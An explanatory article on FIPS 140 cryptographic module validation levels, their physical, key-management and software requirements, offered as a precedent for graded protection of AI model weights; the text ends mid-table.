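# FIPS 140 validation levels as a precedent for graded security of AI model weights

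## What FIPS 140 is and who runs it

FIPS 140 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140) is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and hold the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the standard, which grades modules from Level 1 to Level 4. To get a grade, a vendor sends the product to an independent laboratory. If it passes, the United States and Canada jointly issue a certificate for that version at that level. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* puts the total so far at over 5,000 certified modules, of which more than 1,000 are active.

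Outside government purchasing, that record bears on whether a valuable digital secret can get graded protection that someone other than its owner has checked. Developers of AI models face this question over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5. FIPS 140 offers some thirty years of practice with a broadly similar scale.

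### A key-storage card in a server

A tax agency might keep its records encrypted on disk and store the decryption key on a card plugged into one of its servers. When a clerk opens a file, the server sends the encrypted record to the card, and the card returns the readable text. The key stays on the card. A dedicated device like this, which stores keys and uses them internally on request, is called a hardware security module (HSM).

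The card is also a cryptographic module under FIPS 140. The current version of FIPS 140 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012). That standard defines a module as the set of hardware, software or firmware (code stored in the hardware itself) that implements security functions within an explicitly defined perimeter, called the cryptographic boundary. A software library that other programs call can therefore be a module too.

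Suppose the boundary of the tax agency's card runs around its metal cover. The laboratory examines the chips and code under the cover, but not the server, the disks or the clerk's laptop. The boundary's location matters because a thief who takes over the server can send the card one record after another for decryption without ever obtaining the key. The card could still keep its certificate.

FIPS 140-3 calls the values that the card must protect sensitive security parameters, or SSPs. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a consultancy's guide, explains that the term covers both critical and public security parameters. The record key and the administrator's password are critical, because anyone who learns them can defeat the card. A public parameter might be the key that the card uses to check that a firmware update comes from the vendor. Anyone may read that key, but an attacker who replaced it could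 load their own firmware. ISO/IEC likewise say that disclosure compromises a critical parameter, while unauthorized modification or substitution compromises either kind.

Zeroization means erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. The agency zeroizes the card before throwing it away. At the higher levels, a card may also zeroize itself when it detects that someone is opening the case.

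### Vendor, laboratory, government, buyer

Before the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), each government office had to evaluate encryption products itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to support each office's evaluation separately, according to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The CMVP, which the U.S. and Canadian governments announced on July 17, 1995, replaced the separate evaluations with a single one. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a branch of Canada's Communications Security Establishment, now run it jointly.

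The vendor designs the card, decides which services the card offers and defines the cryptographic boundary. It also supplies the material for the security policy, a public document that gives the rules the card operates under. Then it takes the card and documents to an accredited laboratory of its choice.

The laboratory reviews the documentation and source code, runs the prescribed tests and writes a report. This is called conformance testing because the testers check the card against a fixed list of requirements, rather than trying to break it by any means they can think of. If the card misses a requirement, the laboratory may work with the vendor to fix the problem before anything goes to the government. A laboratory that submits a nonconforming module faces penalties.

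The vendor chooses the laboratory and contracts with it, which could encourage lenient testing. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security partly address this risk by requiring separation between the two. A laboratory may not test a module if it designed, built or coded any part of it, wrote original documentation for it, or has a stake in it. It may not own any part of the vendor's company, and the two must have completely separate management. The laboratory may explain the standard to the vendor at any time. It may also put the vendor's existing documents into the required format, provided it can trace the result back to the originals. These rules stop laboratories from testing their own work, but commercial pressure remains because a dissatisfied vendor can take its next module elsewhere.

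The CMVP's reviewers work from the laboratory's submission and ask the laboratory technical questions. Once they are satisfied with the answers, they issue the certificate and add the module to a public list. Strictly, validation is this decision by the CMVP, not the laboratory's finding that the module passed its tests. The CMVP also works with the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) to accredit the laboratories, by setting a proficiency exam and taking part in site visits.

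The buyer, in this case the tax agency, has to confirm that the card is on the list, that the version it received matches the certificate, and that the boundary and services suit the job. Nobody else in the chain checks how the agency will use the card.

### Whose information, and against whom

US federal agencies must use validated cryptography whenever they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. NIST has said that data protected by non-validated cryptography "would be considered unprotected plaintext", however good the cryptography is. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security only recommends that government departments use validated modules for what Canada calls Protected information. Private companies may choose to adopt the standard.

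FIPS 140 does not cover classified information, and classified systems rely on separate approvals. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, allows an agency to use a module approved for classified work in place of a validated one. It does not authorize using a validated module in place of one approved for classified work.

The same document gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, and states that good design should make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Foreign intelligence services are not among the examples. Their absence doesn't prove that one could defeat a Level 4 device, but it does mean that nobody should read the four levels as a scale that ends with protection against the most capable states. NIST also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module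 is secure," and leaves the operator to decide whether the protection is enough and to accept any remaining risk.

### From 140-1 to 140-3

A working group from government and industry developed the first version, FIPS 140-1, which appeared in 1994. According to NIST's Federal Register notice (2019), the group wanted levels because the modules would protect different kinds of data in different places. The data ranged from low-value administrative records through million-dollar transfers to information that protects lives, and the modules might sit in a guarded facility, an office or a completely unprotected location. The four levels let a buyer pay for less physical protection for a card in a guarded vault than for the same card in a roadside cabinet.

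FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001. According to NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*, it was signed on May 25 and took effect on November 15. Laboratories could submit reports against either version until May 25, 2002, and only against FIPS 140-2 from then on.

The next revision took eighteen years. NIST reviewed the standard after five years, as planned, but could not get agreement on a successor. Even the number of levels was unsettled. A 2007 draft proposed five, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) went back to four. Consensus came only after the 2012 revision of ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard that had grown out of earlier versions of FIPS 140. In 2015 NIST asked the public about using the international standard. Seventeen organizations and individuals replied. According to the Federal Register, eleven favored a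 revised standard, five were neutral and one was opposed.

FIPS 140-3 is dated March 22, 2019, and took effect that September. Testing under it began on September 22, 2020. The CMVP set September 21, 2026 as the last active day for FIPS 140-2 certificates.

FIPS 140-3 is short because its substance is in other documents. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, ISO/IEC 19790 contains the requirements, ISO/IEC 24759 contains the tests, and NIST's SP 800-140 series modifies both where the CMVP requires something different. NIST moved to the ISO/IEC standards because US law directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards where they can, and because vendors now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide.

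Seven of the commenters were concerned about the move because ISO sells its standards, while anyone could read FIPS 140-2 for free. NIST responded by offering a limited number of copies. One commenter also feared that the United States would have to follow any changes to the international text, and NIST replied that it could still adopt a different standard if an update proved inadequate. ISO/IEC has since published a third edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), which keeps the eleven requirement areas but rewords requirements, adds some and removes others. The CMVP's manual of May 2025 still cites the 2012 edition.

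### Eleven areas, four levels, one overall rating

FIPS 140-3 divides its requirements into eleven areas. The card shows what each of them is about.

| Area | What it concerns on the key-storage card |
|---|---|
| Module specification | What the card consists of, where its boundary runs, which algorithms it offers |
| Module interfaces | The ports and commands through which data enters and leaves |
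| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use which function, and how they prove who they are |
| Software/firmware security | Checks that the card's own code is unaltered |
| Operational environment | The operating system, if any, under the card's code |
| Physical security | The cover, the seals and any sensors |
| Non-invasive security | Attacks that leave the card intact, such as inferring a key from its power consumption |
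| SSP management | How keys and passwords arise, enter, rest, leave and get erased |
| Self-tests | Checks at start-up and under set conditions |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, vendor testing, delivery, guidance and disposal |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defenses against attacks that the other areas leave out |

The cryptography does not get stronger as the levels rise. ISO/IEC state that the cryptographic techniques are identical across all four, so a Level 1 library and a Level 4 device may run the same cipher with the same length of key. What changes is the protection around the cipher. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, puts basic software-only implementations at the bottom and hardened modules with defenses against environmental attack at the top. In outline:

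- Level 1 asks for approved cryptography in a product of ordinary commercial quality.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, so that physical interference leaves visible signs, and access according to the operator's role.
- Level 3 adds stronger physical barriers, erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover, and identification of each operator.
- Level 4 adds detection of intrusion from any direction and built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

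A module receives a rating in each area that has levels, and its overall level is the lowest of those ratings. It must also meet every requirement in the areas without levels. NIST stated this rule for FIPS 140-2, and FIPS 140-3 certificates still list an overall level and any exceptions to it.

Take an invented card with a rating of 3 in ten areas and 2 in physical security:

overall level = min(3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) = 2

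The average is about 2.9, but it doesn't affect the overall level. This seems right as far as it goes, since an attacker can target the weakest area, and strength in the other ten then doesn't help. It also means that a vendor can't raise the overall level by adding protection only to the areas that are cheapest to protect.

But taking the minimum discards information about the individual areas. Suppose a second card gets 3 for physical security and 2 for everything else. Both cards are Level 2 overall. In a locked data center with many administrators, the first card is probably the better choice because it is stronger on operator authentication. In an unattended branch office, where the likely threat is a burglar with simple tools, the agency might well prefer the second. NIST therefore cautions buyers that the rating in a single area may matter more than the overall rating, depending on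 where the module will operate.

Some areas may not apply to a module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the CMVP's register, lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library that supplies cryptography to Go programs, under certificate 5581. The module holds Level 1 overall under FIPS 140-3, with "N/A" for physical security and for non-invasive security. A buyer would have to examine the machine that runs the library to learn how hard it would be to steal keys from it.

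## What each level requires of the physical device

The physical requirements for any module that isn't purely software depend on its level and physical form. FIPS 140-2 covers three forms: single chips (as in a smart card), multi-chip boards that plug into something larger (such as the tax agency's card), and standalone boxes (such as encrypting routers).

FIPS 140-3 keeps most of FIPS 140-2's physical requirements, and the changes mostly affect Levels 3 and 4. AMD's guide for equipment manufacturers, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), describes the same three device shapes under FIPS 140-3 and the same progression from ordinary parts to tamper detection across the whole enclosure.

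### Levels 1 and 2: ordinary parts and visible damage

Level 1 requires production-grade components with standard passivation, a coating that protects the circuitry against environmental and other physical damage. If the device has a cover, that must be production-grade too. These requirements don't stop a thief from opening the device with a screwdriver. Physical maintenance must include erasing every unencrypted secret, but the operator may do this by hand instead of having the device do it automatically, so erasure can depend on a person remembering to do it.

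Level 2 adds a requirement for tamper evidence. The vendor of a plug-in board can meet it by covering the components with a tamper-evident coating, such as a "bleeding" paint that releases a contrasting color when scratched, or by putting the board in an opaque metal or hard plastic enclosure. Any door or removable cover on the enclosure needs a pick-resistant lock or a tamper-evident seal.

A typical seal is an adhesive label across the joint between cover and case. The label sticks to the case more strongly than its layers stick to each other, so peeling tears it or leaves a pattern behind, and pressing it back down doesn't repair it. A thief can get through the seal in seconds, so it only helps if someone inspects it later and knows what an intact one looks like.

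The thief might also scrape off the remains and stick on a fresh seal. Numbered seals make this harder, because an owner who wrote down the original number will notice a different one. AMD notes that FIPS 140-3 moved the requirement for uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals to Level 3. A Level 2 card may therefore carry a seal identical to many others, and the seal's value as evidence then depends on how hard it is to buy a matching one.

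Level 2 coverings must also hide the circuitry, because someone who can see the board can work out, without leaving a mark, which chip holds the keys and where to place a probe. FIPS 140-2 requires the covering to be opaque to visible light. FIPS 140-3 also accepts translucent material, which lets light through but blurs the detail.

### Level 3: when a hard coating is enough

FIPS 140-2 requires a Level 3 device to erase its keys when someone tampers with it only if the module has a door, a removable cover or a maintenance access interface, which is a defined way in for repairs. Many summaries omit this condition. A board set in a solid block of epoxy need not have any of these openings. For such a board, FIPS 140-2 accepts a hard, opaque coating or potting material (resin that fills the space around the components), so the board can get a Level 3 rating in physical security without a tamper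 sensor or an automatic erasure circuit.

The summary table in FIPS 140-2 lists tamper response circuitry at Level 3 but omits the condition in the full text, so the misreading is understandable. FIPS 140-3 keeps the distinction. A one-page table by atsec, an information security company, lists tamper detection and response at Level 3 "for covers and doors" and lists a strong enclosure or coating separately.

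Suppose the condition does apply because the agency's card has a removable lid, with a switch underneath. When the lid comes up, the circuit must immediately erase all unencrypted keys and other critical secrets. The circuit must keep working for as long as the card contains any of these, even when someone has pulled the card out of the server and it has no outside power, so in practice the card usually needs a battery.

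A vendor that uses an enclosure instead of epoxy must make it strong enough that removing or penetrating it will very probably cause serious damage, which FIPS 140-2 explains as meaning that "the module will not function". This is a slightly odd measure of success, because a thief after the record key doesn't need a working card. The requirement makes the attack harder and riskier, but if the memory chip survives when the rest of the board breaks, the thief may still be able to read the key from it.

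A thin probe pushed through a ventilation slot could also touch the circuitry without disturbing the lid or its switch. At Level 3 the vendor must therefore shape any holes or slits to prevent undetected probing, for example with at least one 90-degree bend or a substantial obstruction behind the opening.

Hard materials can also soften when hot or turn brittle when cold. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out the CMVP's changes to the international tests, including a hardness test at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor intends for the module's operation, transport or storage. This improves on testing at room temperature, but the vendor declares the range, and an attacker could exceed it with a heat gun.

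### Level 4: detection around the whole module

If a Level 3 card has a switch under its lid, an attacker can avoid triggering it by drilling through the side. The strong enclosure may make the drilling destructive, but the standard does not require the card to detect it. At Level 4, a plug-in board or a standalone box must have a tamper-detection envelope, a layer of sensors around the whole module.

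One design FIPS 140-2 mentions for boards is a flexible printed circuit on mylar, a thin plastic film, with conductors that run back and forth across it. The manufacturer wraps this film around the board. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through the conductors and detects changes. A drill bit that cuts a conductor breaks the circuit, and one that presses two conductors together changes the resistance. Either change triggers the erasure.

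The card can erase its most sensitive key quickly because it holds the key in battery-backed memory, which loses its contents without power. A small battery powers the memory when the server is off and can also run the monitor. On an alarm, the circuit overwrites the memory, cuts its power or does both. A flat battery is fairly safe because the memory loses the key at about the same time as the monitor stops working.

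FIPS 140-2 requires the envelope to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving "to an extent sufficient for accessing" the unencrypted secrets. A hole too small for that may pass between two conductors without triggering an alarm. Whether an envelope complies therefore depends partly on the spacing of its conductors and on the laboratory's judgment about what an attacker could do through a small hole.

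A standalone box has more room, so FIPS 140-2 allows its vendor to use cover switches or motion detectors (ultrasonic, infrared or microwave) as well as the films and brittle circuits that suit boards. A single chip has almost no room, and at Level 4 the standard accepts a hard, opaque coating instead of an envelope. Prying the coating off must be likely to wreck the chip, and any solvent that dissolves it must be likely to dissolve or seriously damage the chip too. So even the top level of FIPS 140-2 does not always involve active tamper response.

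| Level | Single chip | Plug-in board | Standalone box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade chip with standard passivation | Production-grade parts, and a production-grade cover if there is one | Production-grade parts in a metal or hard plastic enclosure |
| 2 | Opaque tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Opaque tamper-evident coating, potting or enclosure, or an opaque case with locks or seals on any openings | Opaque enclosure with locks or seals on any openings |
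| 3 | Hard opaque coating, or an enclosure that probably wrecks the chip when someone forces it | Hard opaque coating or potting, or the rules for a box | Hard opaque potting, or an enclosure that probably wrecks the module when someone forces it |
| 4 | Hard opaque coating that resists prying and solvents | Detection envelope with automatic erasure | Detection envelope with automatic erasure |

*Requirements by shape of device under FIPS 140-2. At Level 3, any door, removable cover or maintenance access also needs tamper response.*

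FIPS 140-2 requires tamper evidence even on devices that detect tampering, so a Level 4 card must still show marks after an attack. If an agency finds a card with no keys in it, these marks help the agency tell whether someone attacked the card or it broke on its own.

An equipment manufacturer can buy some of these functions ready-made. AMD sells a block of logic for its programmable chips that monitors the debugging port, accepts signals from tamper sensors elsewhere in the product, and can erase a key from battery-backed memory. But a chip with anti-tamper features does not by itself make the card around it Level 3 or Level 4, because the manufacturer still has to build the block into its design and supply the coatings and the enclosure.

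### Abnormal voltage and temperature

Electronics work reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage and temperature. Outside that range they malfunction, and an attacker can sometimes control which error occurs. Suppose the card compares the password an operator typed with the stored one, then runs an instruction that refuses access if the two differ. If the supply voltage drops as that instruction runs, the processor may skip it and continue as if the password were correct. This attack doesn't require opening the case or finding a flaw in the encryption algorithm.

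Memory that normally loses its contents without power can keep them longer when very cold, so a thief who chills the card before cutting the power may find a key that should have disappeared.

FIPS 140 offers two ways to deal with these risks. With environmental failure protection (EFP), circuitry on the card continuously measures temperature and voltage, and if either leaves the normal range, it shuts the card down or immediately erases the unencrypted secrets. Environmental failure testing (EFT) uses analysis, simulation and tests before the card goes on sale to provide reasonable assurance that a card without such circuitry won't expose its secrets when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

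FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 differ most clearly in their requirements for environmental failure. FIPS 140-2 had none at Levels 1 to 3 and let Level 4 vendors choose between protection and testing. Under FIPS 140-3, according to atsec, a Level 3 module needs either protection or testing, and a Level 4 module needs protection, so its vendor can no longer rely on a test report in place of sensors.

The stricter rule makes sense because a test result covers only the samples and conditions that the laboratory used, while sensors work on every card in the field, whatever the attacker tries, as long as they respond quickly enough. FIPS 140-2 set the temperature range for testing at −100 °C to +200 °C. Liquid nitrogen, a common laboratory coolant, boils at −196 °C, so a card could pass the whole test and still behave unpredictably when an attacker uses it to cool the card.

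FIPS 140-2 defines the voltage limits by their effect and gives no figures. The range runs from the smallest negative voltage to the smallest positive voltage that causes "the zeroization of the electronic devices or circuitry", and includes reversed polarity. The same rule can therefore apply to a smart-card chip and a router, which run at very different voltages.

FIPS 140-3 also defines the temperature test by its effects on the module. In the Level 3 version that Schaffer gives, the tester starts at a normal operating temperature and lowers it until the module shuts down or erases its unprotected secrets. The tester then raises the temperature from normal until the module shuts down, enters an error state or erases those secrets. The vendor may also choose between a sensor and testing separately for each condition, so a card could have a voltage sensor and rely on testing for temperature.

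Shutting down and erasing the key are both acceptable responses. If a card shuts down in the cold, its key is still inside, and a thief can warm it up and try something else. Erasing the key makes the card useless to the thief, but it also means the agency could lose its key when an air conditioner fails. Schaffer's requirements require the vendor to state in the public security policy which response the card uses, so a buyer can check before buying.

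Level 4 of FIPS 140-3 also requires protection against fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip to make it malfunction. ISO/IEC call this fault induction and list transient voltages, radiation, lasers and clock skewing (disturbing the regular pulse that times the chip's operations) as techniques. The password example above is fault injection if the attacker causes the voltage drop at a chosen moment. Environmental sensors may not be enough to stop such attacks, because a very short pulse can end before a slow sensor reacts, and a laser can disrupt one part of a chip without changing the supply voltage or overall temperature much. A common defense is to have the card run a critical check twice and continue only if the results agree.

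### Attacks that leave the case closed

Non-invasive attacks infer secrets from measurements taken outside the device. A chip's power consumption varies with the data it handles, its circuits emit weak electromagnetic signals, and some calculations take longer than others. Anyone with the card on a workbench can measure all three without breaking a seal or a mesh.

Sometimes one measurement is enough. Some public-key methods go through the secret key bit by bit. For every bit the chip squares a number, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies. Suppose the two operations leave different shapes on a recording of the chip's power use, and the recording shows this sequence:

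square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply

A square followed by a multiply means 1, and a square alone means 0. The key bits are 1, 0, 1, 1.

Usually the signal is fainter, and the attacker needs statistics. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the card's power use over many operations on known data. They then guess one byte of the key, calculate how the power use should have varied if the guess were right, and see which guess fits the recordings best. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes and each byte has 256 possible values:

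guesses needed = 16 × 256 = 4,096

Guessing the whole key at once would take up to 2^128 tries, about 3.4 × 10^38. The attack works because it targets each byte of the key separately, which a well-designed cipher never allows from the encrypted data alone.

According to atsec, FIPS 140-3 requires vendors at Levels 1 and 2 to document their countermeasures and how effective they are. Levels 3 and 4 also require testing, which needs a pass mark that defines how many recordings the laboratory may take and how strong a trace of the key counts as a failure.

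The first edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2016) set a time limit and separate pass/fail conditions for Level 3 and Level 4, covering power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and timing. Under the second edition (ISO/IEC, 2024), laboratories test at the module's declared boundary, using the inputs and outputs available there, so a tester would measure the agency's card from outside its cover.

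The CMVP has probably not put this test into force, though. ISO/IEC 19790 leaves the choice of metrics to an annex, which the CMVP has replaced with its own document, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). NIST released a draft revision for public comment in August 2021. NIST's list of governing documents, updated in November 2025, still showed the revision as a draft and did not include ISO/IEC 17825. The document in force dates from 2020, so it can't have adopted the 2024 edition.

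An overall Level 3 or Level 4 rating therefore does not prove that anyone measured the card's power use. The certificate has a separate entry for non-invasive security, and "N/A" there means that the rating provides no assurance on this point.

### The same card, stolen at each level

Suppose a burglar breaks into the tax agency on a Saturday night, takes the card and copies the encrypted disks. The card holds the record key unencrypted. On Monday the agency finds the slot empty, so it knows about the theft whatever the card's validation level, but it also wants to know whether the burglar can now read the records.

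If a burglar steals a Level 1 card, the agency should assume the burglar can read the key by taking off the cover, if there is one, and connecting a probe to the memory. This takes some skill with electronics, but the card does nothing to prevent it. A Level 2 card is hardly better in this situation. The burglar has to tear a seal first, but nobody from the agency will see the torn seal because the burglar has the card.

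Tamper evidence helps if the card comes back. Suppose the burglar returns it on Sunday night, so that everything seems normal on Monday. A Level 1 card need not carry any sign of what happened. A Level 2 card has a damaged seal, but the agency only finds out if someone inspects it. If a technician checks the seals every 90 days and the break-in could fall on any day between checks, then:

average time before discovery = 90 / 2 = 45 days

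The break-in can go undetected for the full 90 days, or may never be detected if the technician only glances at the server rack. Until it is detected, the agency keeps encrypting new records under a key that the burglar has. The vendor can supply a good seal, but the owner is responsible for inspecting it, and the card's certificate doesn't show whether the owner does.

The result at Level 3 depends on how the vendor built the card. If it has a lid with a switch, lifting the lid erases the card. A better-informed burglar drills through the side instead, hoping to reach the memory before wrecking it. If the card is a block of epoxy, no alarm goes off, and the burglar can grind at it for weeks. The attempt will probably still fail, since the hard material should make serious damage likely, but the agency can't tell from an empty slot whether it did, so it would be wise to treat the key as lost.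 If the burglar tries to return the card, the damage will probably show or the card won't work.

At Level 4, the burglar should hit the envelope no matter which side he drills from. The card then erases the key, leaving him with encrypted disks and an empty card. If he returns the card, the agency can discover the tampering more easily, without looking at a seal, because the first clerk who tries to open a file will find that the card no longer decrypts anything.

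This protection also leaves the agency without its key, so nobody can read the tax records again unless the agency kept a backup of the key somewhere else. The backup needs protection too, because a burglar who finds it in an office drawer does not need to drill into the device.

A patient burglar could also leave the Level 4 card closed, plug it into another computer and record its power use while it works. The envelope would have nothing to detect. Success would depend on whether the burglar can get the card to run operations without an operator's password, and on how well the vendor disguised the power signal.

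## What each level requires for keys, operators and software

A burglar who plugs an intact card into his own computer can use it only if it accepts his commands. Whether it does depends on the requirements for keys, operators and software, which increase less from level to level than the requirements for the case.

atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) gives the number of assertions, the individual statements a module has to satisfy, at each level. There are 238 at Level 1 and 353 at Level 4. Physical security accounts for 58 of the 115 extra assertions, while the management of keys and other SSPs accounts for only 10, rising from 24 to 34. This is a crude measure, since one assertion may cost a vendor a day and another a year, but it does suggest that most of the rules about keys already apply at Level 1.

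### From random bits to a shared key

The tax agency's record key starts as random bits. A circuit on the card measures something unpredictable, such as electrical noise, and a random bit generator turns the measurements into keys. If the measurements are too predictable, the key is weak however long it is. A 128-bit key made from a seed with only 32 unpredictable bits has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a desktop computer can try them all.

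The rules for generating keys are the same at all four levels. FIPS 140-3 treats the random number generator's internal state and the intermediate values of key generation as critical parameters, because anyone who learns them may be able to calculate the key. In April 2026 the CMVP tightened its guidance on noise sources, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. It now strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and will require this after December 31, 2026.

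Suppose the agency buys a second card as a backup, so both cards need the record key. They can establish it over a network in two ways. In key transport, the first card encrypts the key and sends it to the second. In key agreement, the cards exchange values from which both can calculate the same key, while an eavesdropper can't. At every level, the cards must use approved methods for either process and encrypt any key that travels over a wireless connection.

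The levels differ in how a person may carry the key. At Levels 1 and 2, an administrator may bring it to the second card in plaintext, on a memory stick or a sheet of paper, so anyone who copies the stick or photographs the paper has the key. According to atsec, Levels 3 and 4 permit three methods: encryption, a trusted channel and split knowledge.

A trusted channel links the card to whoever is sending or receiving the secret, and other programs and devices must not be able to read or change what passes through it. A keypad wired directly to a dedicated port on the card could provide one, but the server's ordinary keyboard could not, because malicious software on the server might record the keystrokes. At Level 4, the operator must also use multi-factor authentication for the trusted channel.

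At every level, the card must block its data output while someone enters a key by hand. Schaffer also requires the vendor to document how the card separates its output paths from key generation, manual key entry and zeroization. Without that separation, a programming error could send a newly entered key out with ordinary data.

### Splitting a key between two people

With split knowledge, several people each carry a component of the key, and none of them knows the key itself. One way to do this uses XOR (exclusive or), an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To split an eight-bit key, the first card generates a random component A and XORs it with the key to get component B:

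key = 10110010

component A = 01101101

component B = key XOR A = 11011111

One administrator takes A to the second card and another takes B. The card XORs the two and recovers the key:

A XOR B = 01101101 XOR 11011111 = 10110010

Component A alone reveals nothing about the key because the card chose it at random, independently of the key. Given B, each of the 256 possible keys matches exactly one value of A. For example, if the key were 00000000, A would have to be 11011111. All values of A were equally likely, so the administrator who holds only B can't rule out any key.

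Cutting the key in half would be much worse, because each administrator would know half the bits, leaving 2^64 possibilities for a 128-bit key instead of 2^128. Under Schaffer's test requirements, at least two components must be necessary to rebuild the key, and the vendor must explain why someone missing one component learns nothing about the key except its length. If the explanation is unclear, the tester has to ask for more evidence.

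atsec notes that Levels 3 and 4 require a trusted channel even for split-knowledge procedures. At Level 3, the card must also separately authenticate the person handling each component, and at Level 4 this authentication must be multi-factor. The card can confirm that two accounts logged in, but not that the two administrators have kept their components from each other.

### Storage and use

Once the key is on the card, the standard allows the card at every level to store it unencrypted. Protection for the stored key varies between levels mainly through the physical barriers around the memory and the controls on who can use the card.

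- **Level 1** requires no authentication. The card has to keep its roles and services logically separate, but an operator can simply select a role.
- **Level 2** requires at least role-based authentication, which checks that someone may act as, say, an administrator, without having to establish which administrator it is.
- **Level 3** requires identity-based authentication, so the card must recognize the individual operator and check that this person may take the role.
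- **Level 4** requires multi-factor authentication of the individual, such as a password together with a physical token.

If five administrators share a password on a Level 2 card and one leaves the agency, the other four need a new password, and the card's records can't show which of the five took any earlier action. On a Level 3 card, the agency can remove the departing administrator's account without changing the others.

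The only role a module must have is crypto officer, the operator who sets up the module and manages its keys. ISO/IEC's definition lets a program acting for a person take this role. At every level, the module must prevent anyone from switching to the crypto officer role from another role. Without this rule, someone could log in as a clerk and then gain an administrator's privileges.

From Level 2 upward, operators must replace the factory password after first using it, and the card must enforce its own authentication rules. Instructing administrators in the manual to choose long passwords is not enough if the card accepts short ones.

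### Output and zeroization

The same rules apply when a key leaves the card as when it enters. At Levels 1 and 2, an operator may take out a manually established key in plaintext. At Levels 3 and 4, the key must leave in encrypted form or through the protected procedures described above.

Every module must provide a way to zeroize, or erase, its unprotected keys and other sensitive security parameters. At Level 1, the operator may do this by following written instructions, which is called procedural zeroization. From Level 2 upward, the module must do it itself, for example by overwriting the key with zeros or random data, and signal when it has finished. In September 2025, NIST corrected its guidance on this signal by removing a passage on procedural zeroization, which applies only at Level 1.

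The tester identifies the keys on the card, gives the zeroization command, and then tries to use each unprotected key. The tester also checks that zeroization is fast enough that an attacker can't capture a key before it is erased. This test covers zeroization on command, while the physical requirements cover zeroization after tampering.

Up to Level 3, zeroization may leave keys that the card has encrypted with an approved algorithm or that are inside another validated module within the card. Leaving an encrypted key is reasonable if the key needed to decrypt it is gone, but a zeroized Level 3 card is not necessarily blank. At Level 4, zeroizing all SSPs, protected and unprotected, must return the card to its factory state.

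### Self-tests and the card's own code

All these controls depend on the card working properly, so the standard requires self-tests at every level. Before the card first uses an encryption algorithm after starting, it might encrypt a stored message with a stored test key and compare the result with the known answer. When it generates a public-key pair, it can sign something with the private key and check the signature with the public key.

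The card must determine for itself whether it passed its self-tests. If it fails, it enters an error state and stops all data output. It may then continue with a reduced set of services that don't depend on the faulty part. FIPS 140-2 required the algorithm tests at power-up, while FIPS 140-3 mostly moved them to just before first use.

A server card may run for years without a restart, so start-up tests can miss a fault that develops later. Levels 3 and 4 therefore require the card to repeat its self-tests periodically and automatically, and to keep a log of the most recent error. The vendor must state in the security policy the interval between tests and any conditions under which they may interrupt normal operation.

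The card also checks at start-up that its code has not changed, using methods that get stricter at higher levels. At Level 1, the card may calculate a hash, a short value derived from the code, and compare it with a stored hash. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who can rewrite both the code and the stored hash can make them match. Level 2 requires either a keyed hash or a digital signature. An attacker needs a secret key to forge a keyed hash, but the card must hold that key to do the check.

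Levels 3 and 4 accept only digital signatures to check code. The vendor signs the code with a private key that it can keep on its own premises, and the card verifies the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who reads everything on the card then still can't sign new code. The attacker could still try to replace the public key or make the card skip the check, so signatures also depend on protecting the code that verifies them.

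### Why pure software stops at Level 2

A software library runs in what the standard calls a modifiable operational environment, such as an ordinary server where an administrator can install and change programs. The card's environment does not count as modifiable if its operating system and firmware are fixed or if it accepts only controlled updates.

At Level 2, the operating system must limit what each user can access and keep an audit log. In Schaffer's procedure, the tester configures the system and then tries to read or change keys while the library is working, both with and without permission. The library may contain only executable code, which ISO/IEC defines to exclude source code and code that the computer compiles as it runs.

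FIPS 140-3 has no requirements for a modifiable environment above Level 2. By atsec's count, the operational environment area has 8 assertions at Level 1, 28 at Level 2 and none at Levels 3 and 4. A pure software module therefore can't rate above Level 2 in this area, or overall, because the lowest area rating determines the overall level. FIPS 140-2 had 20 assertions in this area at each of Levels 3 and 4. The third edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC (2025), describes "up to four" levels in each area, whereas the 2012 edition has four.

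The limit makes sense because the library's keys are in the server's memory, and someone who controls the operating system can usually read that memory whatever the library does. A library also has no physical case to seal or surround with sensors. To get a higher rating, the vendor has to put the keys and the code that uses them into hardware.

### From development to disposal

The standard also covers how the vendor develops, tests and delivers the module, and what happens when the owner no longer wants it.

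| Stage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
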